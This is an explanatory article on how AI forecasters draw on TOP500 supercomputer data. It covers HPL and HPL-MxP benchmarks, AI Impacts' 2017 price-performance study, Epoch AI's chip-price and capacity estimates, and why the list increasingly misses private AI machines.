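# How AI forecasters use TOP500 supercomputer data

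## What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners submit a result on one benchmark, a standard program used to compare very different machines. A small group of computer scientists has published the list every June and November since 1993, and no other public record of high-end computing goes back as far in a consistent form. AI forecasters use it because developers train AI models on very large computers, so forecasts of AI often depend on forecasts of computing. In 2017, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, used the list to estimate how fast computing was getting cheaper. Others have used the combined speed of the 500 machines as a measure of the world's computing capacity. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI compared the list with its own data on the machines that train AI models.

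The TOP500 began as an attempt to describe the supercomputer market. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) recounts how Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim used to open a small annual conference with a count of the world's supercomputers. The count was useful while a handful of firms sold one broad type of machine, but by the end of the 1980s the machines differed so much in size and design that it no longer meant much. Meuer and Erich Strohmaier settled on a list of fixed length, ranked by measured speed. They insisted on measurement because manufacturers were publishing estimates for machines that did not work reliably or did not yet exist.

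### How a machine gets on the list

A machine's owner or manufacturer runs the benchmark, High-Performance Linpack (HPL), and submits the result. TOP500 also asks for the maker, model, site, year of installation, field of use, processors and memory. The organisers contact a random sample of sites to verify entries, and they reject any machine assembled only to score well. Even so, *Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) describes the results as self-reported, with almost no independent checks.

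HPL solves a "dense" system of n linear equations in n unknowns, meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation. The program splits the table of coefficients into two triangular tables (LU factorization), after which it can solve the system quickly. The machine's owner chooses n, normally as large as the memory allows, because machines reach their best speed on large problems.

A FLOP is a unit of work, one addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations per second. HPL calculates the work from a formula, ⅔n³ plus smaller terms, rather than counting operations as they happen, and divides the result by the running time to get the speed. The rules therefore forbid shortcuts such as Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations and would make the formula overstate the work.

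LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the list since June 2026, used an n of 37,647,359 for its run, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). The coefficients alone would fill about 11 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²² FLOP for the run. At LineShine's speed of 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s), it must have taken about four and a half hours.

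That measured speed, called Rmax, determines the machine's ranking. The list also gives Rpeak, a theoretical maximum calculated from the hardware's specifications. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it a "paper computation" and gives the example of an old Intel chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second and can complete four operations per cycle, for a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s.

The gap between Rmax and Rpeak varies considerably between machines. In the TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) table, LineShine reached 80% of its Rpeak, while Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, reached 51%. Aurora and Germany's JUPITER Booster have almost the same Rmax, 1.012 and 1.000 exaflop/s, but Aurora's Rpeak is about 60% higher. A researcher who mixes the two measures can find a difference between machines, or a trend over time, that does not exist.

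Rmax measures speed on a single benchmark, Linpack, and Strohmaier and colleagues never claimed that one benchmark could represent scientific computing in general. They chose Linpack in the early 1990s because results already existed for most of the relevant machines, whereas the main alternative covered at most 40% of them. To check how well Rmax reflects useful work, they compared the top machine of each year from 1993 to 2014 with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for outstanding performance on a real scientific application. The winners averaged about half the top machine's Linpack speed. The two series had a near-perfect correlation, but any two series that grow exponentially will correlate closely. Better evidence is that they grew at similar rates, by a factor of 1.89 a year for the top machines and 1.85 for the prizewinners.

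Programs that spend their time fetching data rather than calculating run at much lower speeds. On HPCG, a benchmark of that kind, LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s, about 1% of its HPL result. The HPL result is best understood as a reasonable upper bound on a machine's speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Three series and their growth rates

Researchers draw three different series from the list, and it matters which one they use.

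The speed of the No. 1 machine shows how large a single project has become, at least among projects whose owners wanted the result known. This speed rises in jumps. For example, one government's decision to buy LineShine raised it by more than 20%.

The list total is the sum of Rmax over all 500 machines. It can stand for the installed capacity of the part of the computing world that takes part in the list, which is mainly scientific and industrial. It leans heavily on the top: the five machines at or above one exaflop/s supply about 38% of it. (The speed of the average machine, which some authors plot instead, is the total divided by 500 and so grows at the same rate.)

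The entry threshold is the Rmax of machine No. 500. One new machine, however large, can shift it by at most one place in the ranking, so it is a steadier measure of ordinary large machines, such as those a university or an engineering firm might buy. The threshold also depends on how many owners take part, because many new mid-sized entries raise it even if nobody has built a faster machine.

The three measures grew at different rates in the latest edition. The Russian trade site ServerNews (*Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом*, 2026) reports that the threshold rose 7.3% between June and November 2026, to 2.857 petaflop/s, and the list total rose 4.4%, to 19.57 exaflop/s. The speed of No. 1 did not change. Only 27 of the 500 machines were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever recorded.

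Some authors report growth as a doubling time and others as a yearly factor. If speed doubles every T years, then it grows each year by a factor of

g = 2^(1/T)

since multiplying by g for T years has to give 2. A doubling time of 1.5 years, for example, gives 2^(1/1.5) = 1.59, or growth of 59% a year. That is the rate Strohmaier and colleagues use for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Benhari and colleagues take the interval as two years, which comes to only 1.41 times a year. A series growing at 1.5 times a year would thus be slower than Moore's law in the first paper and faster in the second.

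The yearly growth factor can also be split into its causes. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the threshold grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008 and 1.55 a year afterwards. Over eleven years, the first rate gives growth of roughly 1,000 times and the second roughly 100 times. To explain the slowdown, they split growth among new machines without special processors into speed per processor and number of processors. Speed per processor rose steadily, by a factor of about 1.45 a year. The number of processors per machine rose by a factor of 1.29 a year until 2008 but only 1.07 a year afterwards (1.45 × 1.07 gives the 1.55). Most of the slowdown therefore came from buyers enlarging their machines more slowly. Any growth rate from the list combines better hardware with bigger purchases, and a forecaster usually wants only one of them.

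### Number formats, and why LineShine is not first at everything

Everything so far concerns 64-bit arithmetic, or FP64. A computer stores a number with a fractional part in a fixed number of bits, some for its digits and some for its magnitude. A 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit format about seven, a 16-bit format three or four, and an 8-bit format little more than one. According to the website of the benchmark HPL-MxP, simulations in physics or chemistry mostly need 64-bit accuracy, while 32 bits or fewer are enough for machine learning. Training a model consists of a very large number of small, noisy corrections, so a little added rounding error does limited harm.

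Low precision is attractive because it is fast. A number half as long takes half the memory, so the same connections carry twice as many numbers per second. The circuits that multiply short numbers are also much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. AI chips devote large areas to units that only multiply matrices in low precision.

On LineShine, halving the length of the numbers from 64 bits to 32, and again to 16, only doubles the theoretical peak speed each time. Dongarra gives the peak as 2.7 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 5.4 in 32-bit and 11 in 16-bit. For 8-bit whole numbers, the figure is about 40 exa-operations per second.

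HPL doesn't measure any of this extra speed, since its rules require 64-bit arithmetic throughout, but a companion benchmark called HPL-MxP does. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes how the machine carries out the LU factorization, which is nearly all of the work, in lower precision and then corrects the rough solution in repeated small steps. The final answer is as accurate as one from 64-bit arithmetic, and the machine reaches it much sooner.

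The results for June 2026, from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), put the machines in a different order:

| Machine | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |
| El Capitan (United States) | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Frontier (United States) | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| Aurora (United States) | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank, Japan) | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 times |

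(For El Capitan the *Highlights* print a gain of 9.6, which relates to an older HPL score of 1.742.)

LineShine ranked first on HPL but fourth on HPL-MxP, where it ran at less than half the speed of El Capitan, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory machine it had displaced at the top of the HPL ranking. LineShine's HPL-MxP speed was only 3.6 times its HPL speed. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes this small gain to a design that uses only general-purpose processors, with no separate low-precision accelerators. The processors do contain matrix units, but by Dongarra's figures their 16-bit peak is only four times their 64-bit peak. The HPL-MxP run used 16-bit arithmetic, so a gain of 3.6 times is close to the most the hardware allows.

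CHIE-4, by contrast, uses Nvidia B200 chips, which are primarily AI chips, and ranks only 21st on the TOP500. LineShine is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on HPL but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP.

HPL-MxP is not a test of AI performance, however. It still solves linear equations, and the score depends on the number format the entrant picks. Lockwood points out in *HPL MxP* that going from 16 to 8 bits roughly doubles the score for the same problem solved to the same accuracy. After 8-bit entries started appearing around November 2025, the benchmark's rules changed to require at least 16 bits. Modern AI work often uses 8 bits or fewer, so even this benchmark leaves out part of what an AI chip can do.

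When LineShine took first place, several experts warned against reading the result as a Chinese lead in AI. They told Reuters, in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), that the machine is not necessarily the world's fastest for AI work, partly because of the benchmark and partly because of which organisations submit systems. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation said that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, submitted their systems. Goodrich gave no figures and did not specify a benchmark. Addison Snell, who heads the research firm Intersect360, was less surprised by the machine's speed than by China's decision to submit it after three years without new entries. Snell thought China wanted recognition. This is a reason to be careful about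 using the list as evidence of what China owns, since LineShine existed before outsiders could count it.

### What the list does not record

The June 2026 data file (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026) has fields for each machine's Rmax, Rpeak, HPL problem size, number of processor cores, electrical power, manufacturer, site, country, year and area of use. Some fields are empty; for example, Microsoft's Eagle has no power figure.

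The TOP500 has no field for price. Users have asked for costs, and Strohmaier and colleagues agreed in 2015 that more data would help, but said that someone would first have to define consistently what to collect. This is difficult because a supercomputer contract may or may not include the building, the storage and years of maintenance. Anyone who wants the price of a FLOP/s has to find the prices elsewhere.

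The TOP500 list has no field for low-precision speed. HPL-MxP results appear in a separate table, which covered ten machines in the June *Highlights*. For the other machines, a researcher has to identify the chips from the system description, estimate how many there are, and multiply that number by the manufacturer's specified low-precision speed per chip.

The list's largest omission is entire machines whose owners do not submit results. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois among the institutions that do not submit, some of which have run HPL for their own purposes. Most large cloud companies do not submit either. Eagle, a 561 petaflop/s machine from 2023, is the only machine in the top ten from a large cloud company.

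## AI Impacts and the price of supercomputer performance

Forecasters wanted a price series for computing because they hoped it would show when human-level AI would become affordable. A forecaster estimates how many FLOP/s such a system would need, compares that with what a given budget buys today, and extends the price trend until the budget is large enough. If the speed a dollar buys grows tenfold every D years, and today's budget falls short by a factor of F, then

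wait = D × log₁₀(F)

In 2017, AI Impacts described a common use of the price trend, which is to estimate how long it will take for computing per dollar to rise by a given amount. Computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century, and AI Impacts wanted to know whether it was still growing that fast. A 1,000-fold increase would take 12 years if computing per dollar grew tenfold every four years, but 45 years if each tenfold increase took 15 years.

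### A brain-emulation forecast from 2008

An earlier forecast had already used the TOP500 in this way. Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a particular brain in detail and run a working model of it on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, tried to work out when computers would be fast and cheap enough for it. From the TOP500 results for 1993 to 2008, they calculated that supercomputer speed grew tenfold every 3.7 years. The list has no prices, so they used a single machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran at 1.026 petaflop/s and cost about $100 million. This gave them a formula for any year t:

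million FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten or more at any date.

They estimate that a model of the brain's neurons and the signals between them would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that a model that included the electrical state of each part of a neuron would need 10²². They project that $1 million would buy these speeds in 2019 and 2033, respectively, or more cautiously in 2042 and 2068, based on the prices of ordinary computers.

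The supercomputer dates do not follow from the formula, which gives 2026 and 2041 for a budget of $1 million. For $100 million, the full price of Roadrunner, it gives 2019 and 2033. The table's budget therefore seems to be wrong by a factor of 100, which shifts the dates by about seven years.

The growth rate is a bigger problem. The tenfold rise every 3.7 years is in the speed of the machines, and Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that the number of processors per machine was rising too. Speed per dollar grows at the same rate only if the price of a top machine stays constant. For a separate set of computers with known prices, Sandberg and Bostrom found that Linpack speed per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. At that rate, $100 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2031 instead of 2019.

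### The 2017 study

AI Impacts' *Price-performance trend in top supercomputers* (2017) uses the measured speed, Rmax, of each of the ten fastest machines on the TOP500. AI Impacts found prices for nine of them, from what it called "a variety of less credible sources", and divided each machine's price by its speed.

Sunway TaihuLight, at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, China, was the cheapest, at $2.94 per GFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s). DatacenterDynamics reported that it cost 1.8 billion yuan, which is $273 million at 6.6 yuan to the dollar. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, gives its speed as 93 petaflop/s, or 93 million GFLOP/s. Dividing the cost by the speed gives $2.94 per GFLOP/s.

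AI Impacts also found that the best available price had roughly halved in four to five years, and converted this to a tenfold fall in 13 to 17 years. The conversion is correct, because a tenfold fall takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 halvings, but the data cover only about one of these and the rest are extrapolated.

The halving in price probably depends on two machines, Titan and TaihuLight. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) puts the cost of Titan, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory machine that led the list in November 2012, at about $4,000 an hour over three years, or $105 million. Titan ran HPL at 17.6 petaflop/s, so it cost about $6 per GFLOP/s, twice as much as TaihuLight, which entered the list 3.6 years after Titan took first place. If the price halved in those 3.6 years, it would fall tenfold in about 12 years. If the halving is measured up to late 2017, when AI Impacts had found nothing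 cheaper than TaihuLight, a tenfold fall would take about 17 years. AI Impacts warned that the slope was ambiguous with so few machines.

Japan's K computer, from 2011, did not fit the trend. AI Impacts noted that it cost much more per GFLOP/s than even earlier machines, but did not explain why. The K computer project had a total budget of about 112 billion yen, or $1.4 billion at the time, and Fujitsu's *"K computer" Achieves Goal of 10 Petaflops* (2011) gives its HPL speed as 10.51 petaflop/s. That is $133 per GFLOP/s, 45 times as much as TaihuLight. The high price was not due to poor performance on the benchmark, since K reached 93% of its theoretical peak and TaihuLight only 74%.

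The most likely explanation is that the budget covered a national development project that began in 2006, not just the finished hardware. The yen was also very strong in 2011. At the 2017 exchange rate of about 112 yen to the dollar, K's price drops to $95 per GFLOP/s. On a trend line from K to TaihuLight, prices would have halved about every ten months. AI Impacts avoided this problem by following only the lowest price, but that left it with very few machines.

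### The hundredfold gap between TaihuLight and a graphics card

AI Impacts could not explain why TaihuLight cost about 100 times as much per GFLOP/s as some graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that also suit other highly parallel work. The cheapest GPUs cost about $0.03 per GFLOP/s at their theoretical peak. Machines run below their peak speed, but AI Impacts thought this would account for a factor of only about two.

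The number format accounts for much more. HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic, but the $0.03 price is for 32-bit. AI Impacts' price table lists GPU prices per GFLOP/s of $0.03 to $0.30 in 32-bit and $0.30 to $0.80 in 64-bit. Gaming cards are particularly slow in 64-bit because games have little use for it. The GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 card from 2017, has a peak of about 10,600 GFLOP/s in 32-bit but only 332 in 64-bit. Its price per GFLOP/s is $0.07 in 32-bit and $2.11 in 64-bit.

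AI Impacts counted only the retail price of the card, whereas a supercomputer's price also includes processors, memory and a network. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Epoch AI's data on such machines, estimates that a server costs 1.64 times as much as the AI chips inside it and that networking multiplies the total by another 1.23, so the whole system costs about twice as much as its chips. The factor is probably higher for cheap gaming cards, since the rest of the server costs about the same whichever cards it holds.

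The last adjustment is for measured speed. If a GPU system reached the same share of its peak as TaihuLight, 74%, its price per GFLOP/s would rise by a factor of 1.3. Starting from the cheapest card, the adjustments give:

| Adjustment | Factor | Price per GFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest GPU, 32-bit, peak speed, card only | | $0.03 |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 10 | $0.30 |
| Whole system | 2.0 | $0.61 |
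| Measured speed | 1.3 | $0.81 |

TaihuLight still costs 3.6 times as much. The same adjustments to the top of AI Impacts' 64-bit range, $0.80, give $2.17, and TaihuLight then costs only 1.4 times as much. Some of the remaining difference must come from what the Chinese price covers. According to DatacenterDynamics, the 1.8 billion yuan included the building, research and development, and software. A GPU maker also has to recover its development costs, but it can spread them over millions of cards, while TaihuLight has 40,960 processors.

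The gap therefore exists mostly because the two prices are for different products. Someone simulating the climate in 64-bit arithmetic would have had little reason to prefer the gaming cards. But AI does not need 64-bit arithmetic, so $2.94 was far too high an estimate of what computing for AI cost in 2017.

### How reliable are supercomputer prices?

Even a factor of 3.6 is not much larger than the normal uncertainty in a supercomputer's price. Pilz and colleagues found reported costs for only a minority of their machines, mostly public ones. Some of these costs were planned contract values rather than final spending, and some may have included several years of operating costs. For the other machines, they multiplied the number of chips by a public price, added the server and network costs, and applied a 15% discount. They estimate that the true hardware cost is within a factor of about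 three of their figure in 90% of cases.

The discount is one of the main uncertainties, because buyers negotiate it in private. Pilz and colleagues apply a 15% discount to every machine but cite a report that Oak Ridge got nearly 50% off the GPUs for Summit. Titan must have had a large discount too. Its 18,688 Nvidia K20X cards had a release price of $7,699 each, or $144 million in total, well above the $105 million that AI Impacts' figure implies for the whole machine.

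Contract prices can overstate or understate the cost of a machine. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* gives the example of Horizon, a machine for the Texas Advanced Computing Center with a budget of $457 million. That budget also covers changes to a data centre, space, power and cooling, and The Next Platform guesses that the machine itself accounts for about $200 million. Aurora's price fell after long delays, when Intel wrote off $300 million of a $500 million deal. Aurora's speed thus cost $0.49 per GFLOP/s at the original price, or $0.20 at the price left after the write-off.

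If two prices each have an independent error of up to a factor of three, as in Pilz and colleagues' estimate, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of about five. The apparent halving that AI Impacts found could then be anything from a tenfold fall to a 2.5-fold rise.

For example, Epoch AI gives the reported cost of Frontier, at Oak Ridge, as $200 million, but the contract that the US Department of Energy announced in 2019 was worth more than $600 million, including some technology development. The higher figure is more plausible. Frontier has about 37,600 accelerator chips, so by Pilz and colleagues' formula, a total of $200 million implies a list price of about $3,100 per chip, and $600 million implies about $9,300. The K20X had cost $7,699 a decade earlier. Pilz and colleagues also give about $200 million as the cost of Summit, Frontier's predecessor, so someone may have confused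 the two machines.

The choice of cost figure for Frontier makes a large difference to the trend. Frontier entered the list in June 2022, six years after TaihuLight, at 1.102 exaflop/s. If it cost $600 million, the price was $0.54 per GFLOP/s and had halved every 2.5 years since TaihuLight. If it cost $200 million, the price was $0.18 per GFLOP/s and had halved every 1.5 years. Both halving times are shorter than the four to five years that AI Impacts found in 2017.

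### Epoch AI's chip prices

Even the trend in the price of 64-bit performance may now be a poor guide to the price of AI computing. The Next Platform reports that demand from AI companies has made GPUs much more expensive, and it expects a fixed budget to buy considerably less 64-bit performance from the next supercomputers than it did from El Capitan. Meanwhile, newer AI chips keep offering more low-precision performance per dollar.

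Epoch AI now measures that performance directly, using estimates of how many AI chips each company sells. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

across 24 types of chip. A chip that accounts for half the quarter's spending therefore gets half the weight. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that performs 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores the same as one that performs 200 trillion 8-bit operations.

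By this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. In the 2017 supercomputer series, the price of performance halved every four to five years, which implies growth of only 15% to 19% a year.

AI Impacts tracked the best price among a few famous machines, in 64-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI measures how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys, in the formats that AI developers use. The average is well below the best available. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average purchase at the end of 2025. This is partly because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners as the TPU's price, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

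The older series was closer to the cost of a working machine because it used measured speeds and, at least in principle, the price of a whole system. Epoch AI uses peak speeds from specification sheets and the price of the chip or card alone. If servers and networks get more expensive relative to chips, or software uses a smaller share of the peak speed, Epoch AI's series will overstate the improvement.

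Computing that is 1,000 times too expensive today would become affordable in about 17 years if performance per dollar grows at Epoch AI's rate, and in 40 to 50 years at AI Impacts' rate. But Epoch AI's rate comes from only three years of data. In that period, performance per dollar rose by just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

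## The list's total as a measure of the world's computing capacity

Forecasters also want to know how much computing capacity exists, because it limits the largest model anyone could train and the number of AI systems that could run at once. The list's total is a convenient stand-in because it is a single public number, updated every six months. The forecasting site Metaculus has used it to resolve questions about the growth of computing. Organisations such as the World Bank and the OECD have used countries' shares of the list as a rough indicator of national capacity.

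The list's total covers only a small part of the world's computing capacity. AI Impacts estimated that all the world's computers could perform between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2015. The list's total was then 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or between 0.03% and 0.2% of that estimate. The total can still show how fast the world's capacity is growing as long as its share stays about the same, but the list's share of AI computing has been shrinking quickly.

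### Growth of the total since 2023

The totals below come from TOP500 and, for the latest edition, ServerNews. The table skips the two editions between June 2023 and November 2024.

| Edition | List total (exaflop/s) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 5.24 | |
| November 2024 | 11.72 | +124% |
| June 2025 | 13.84 | +18% |
| November 2025 | 14.99 | +8% |
| June 2026 | 18.73 | +25% |
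| November 2026 | 19.57 | +4% |

Over the last two years the total grew by a factor of 1.67, or 1.29 a year. That is slower than Moore's law, even on the slower reading of a doubling every two years, or 1.41 a year. It is also slower than the list's average growth of about 1.65 a year since the first edition in June 1993, when the total was about 1.17 teraflop/s.

Single machines have a large effect on the two-year growth rate. LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s equals 59% of the total's net rise between November 2025 and June 2026. Without LineShine, the total would have risen 10% in those months instead of 25%, and the two-year rate would be a factor of 1.22 a year. The rate also depends on the starting date, and November 2024 is a high base because El Capitan joined the list in that edition. Measured from June 2023, the total grew by a factor of about 1.47 a year.

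The November 2026 list had 27 new machines, a record low. The list a year earlier had 45, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). The largest of the 27, HANGANG at a South Korean research institute, has an Rmax of 343 petaflop/s, equal to about 40% of the net rise in the list's total in November 2026.

Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage of new machines to AI data centres, which are taking much of the new hardware. The Next Platform attributed the weak 2025 list to supercomputer buyers' usual cycles of funding and replacement. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, blames budgets much more than technology. These explanations are compatible, since AI demand also raises chip prices for laboratories with fixed budgets.

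### Growth of AI capacity

Epoch AI counts chips rather than machines. It converts its estimates of chip sales to H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the low-precision speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

Epoch AI's Emberson fitted a trend to the quarterly sales and found that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At a factor of 3.3 a year, capacity grows about elevenfold in two years.

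Epoch AI later reported that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. This is the growth of additions, not of the total stock, but if additions keep growing by a constant factor and owners retire few chips, the stock eventually grows by the same factor. The 3.3 figure includes the 2023 surge, so 2.5 is probably the better guide to the next few years.

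The fairest comparison with the list also uses additions. The list total rose by 3.27 exaflop/s in the year to November 2025 and by 4.58 exaflop/s in the year to November 2026, 1.4 times as much. Without LineShine, the second increase would have been 2.38 exaflop/s, smaller than the first. These are net figures, because old machines drop off the list as new ones arrive. Gross additions also fell in earlier editions. The Next Platform found that the new machines on the November 2025 list had a combined Rpeak of 1.48 exaflop/s, about half that of the new machines in June 2025 and little more than a third of that in November 2024.

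The gap in growth rates gives a rough idea of how fast the list is losing coverage. If s is the share of some kind of computing that appears on the list, then

growth of the list total = growth of the whole × (s this year / s last year)

If the list's total grows by a factor of 1.29 a year and AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5, the ratio of the list's total to AI capacity, s, falls by about half each year. If AI capacity grows by a factor of 3.3, s falls by about 60% a year. These figures are approximate because the list's total is measured in 64-bit arithmetic and AI capacity in low precision.

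### What one private machine would add

Microsoft's Eagle makes it possible to estimate how a private AI machine would score, because it uses ordinary AI chips and has an HPL result. Eagle reportedly has 14,400 H100s. The list does not give chip counts, but the number of cores provides a check. The Next Platform explains that "cores" on the list include the processing units inside GPUs. An H100 has 132 of these, and each of Microsoft's servers has eight H100s and two 48-core processors:

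(8 × 132) + (2 × 48) = 1,152 cores per server

TOP500 gives Eagle 2,073,600 cores, which is exactly 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s. Its 561.2 petaflop/s then comes to 39.0 teraflop/s per chip.

Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis that the AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) opened in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. At Eagle's score per H100, 200,000 H100s would score about 7.8 exaflop/s, which is 56% of the list's total for June 2025. That is more than four times the score of El Capitan, which was then No. 1, and 3.5 times LineShine's score.

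This estimate assumes linear scaling, meaning that 14 times as many chips give 14 times the speed. Large machines often do worse, because their chips spend more time waiting for data from one another. Two machines on the June 2026 list suggest that the loss can be very small. Germany's JUPITER Booster has 101 times as many cores as France's ROMEO-2025, with the same chips and the same type of network, and both reach 0.208 teraflop/s per core. KAIROS, a still smaller machine of the same design, is 12% faster per core.

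However, JUPITER's builders designed it for scientific work, and Colossus might be less suited to solving one enormous system of equations. If Colossus reached only 51% of its theoretical peak, as Aurora does, instead of Eagle's 66%, it would score 6.0 exaflop/s, still 2.7 times LineShine's speed.

The Next Platform calculated in 2025 that if supercomputers had kept up with Moore's law, the largest would have a peak of about 8 exaflop/s and the list's combined capacity would be about twice as large. Colossus would have a peak of about 11.8 exaflop/s if each of its chips had the same peak as Eagle's. A machine above the Moore's law trend therefore probably existed by early 2025, but its owner had not entered it in the list. At least at the very top, the list's slowdown partly reflects a change in who builds the largest machines.

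Even if every operator submitted its machines, the list's total would not measure AI capacity, because newer AI chips can be slower at 64-bit arithmetic. SoftBank's CHIE-4 uses Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100. The same arithmetic on its core count (148 units per chip and two 56-core processors per server) gives 511 servers and 4,088 chips. Each chip contributes 33.1 teraflop/s to the HPL score, 15% less than an H100 in Eagle, although the B200 is about 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. A B200 machine with the AI capacity of Colossus would need about 88,000 chips and would score only 2.9 exaflop/s.

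At Eagle's rate, the November 2025 total of 14.99 exaflop/s equals the HPL speed of about 385,000 H100s. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, up from 386,000 a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If anything, this comparison overstates the list's capacity for AI work. LineShine, for example, matches about 56,000 H100s on HPL but only about 11,000 by its 16-bit peak of 11 exaflop/s.

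Most of the capacity missing from the list belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the world had 15 million H100-equivalents, these companies held more than 10 million. Eagle accounts for about 0.1% of their total.

### Why owners do not submit

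One deterrent is that a machine cannot do paying work while it runs HPL. For Colossus, the cost would be modest relative to the machine's value, which is in the billions of dollars. Its 200,000 chips have about 16 petabytes of memory. A problem that filled 85% of it, as LineShine's did, would have about 41 million unknowns and take 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.7 hours at 7.8 exaflop/s. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that is about $700,000 of machine time. Engineers normally need many trial runs to get a good score, so the full cost might be several million dollars.

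A high rank helps a national laboratory show its government what the money bought, but it brings little benefit to an AI company, whose customers have little interest in solving linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The cost of running HPL cannot explain every absence, since some institutions run it and still do not submit their results.

Secrecy is a better explanation for why some owners don't submit their machines. As the Eagle calculation shows, anyone can work out from an entry how many chips a machine has, and an AI company may not want its competitors to know. Some companies still publish figures in a form they choose. For example, OpenAI has reported its capacity in gigawatts of power, and Epoch AI describes OpenAI as the only leading AI developer to have directly disclosed its capacity over time.

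The list's total falls further below the world's computing capacity every year, because the private owners with the least reason to submit their systems are also buying the most chips. This makes the total's growth rate too low as well, which would not happen if private owners had always held the same share of the world's computing.

The list's total misses most AI machines, and it also includes machines that a measure of scientific computing should arguably leave out. Morgan ignores a large group of entries from cloud and telecom companies, mainly in China, on the grounds that they do no real scientific computing.

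### China's withdrawal and return

Sources give different years for China's departure from the list because it happened in stages. The largest machines were the first to be absent. OceanLight, in Qingdao, was running by 2021 with a peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s, but its owner never submitted an official result. Neither did the owner of the later Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, which Morgan puts at 2.05 exaflop/s. Smaller Chinese machines kept joining the list for a while. According to Snell, LineShine was the first new Chinese entry in three years, which means ordinary submissions ended in about 2023.

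The first stage may have been a response to American export controls. In April 2021 the US government restricted exports to several Chinese supercomputing centres, including the one in Shenzhen that now houses LineShine. The centres' operators had reason to fear that publicity would bring further restrictions.

If the two missing machines reached 74% of their peak on HPL, as TaihuLight did, they would have added about 2.6 exaflop/s, or 22%, to the list's total for November 2024. Including them in every list from then on would lower the total's growth over the next two years from a factor of 1.29 a year to 1.24, because they would raise the starting total by a larger percentage than the final one.

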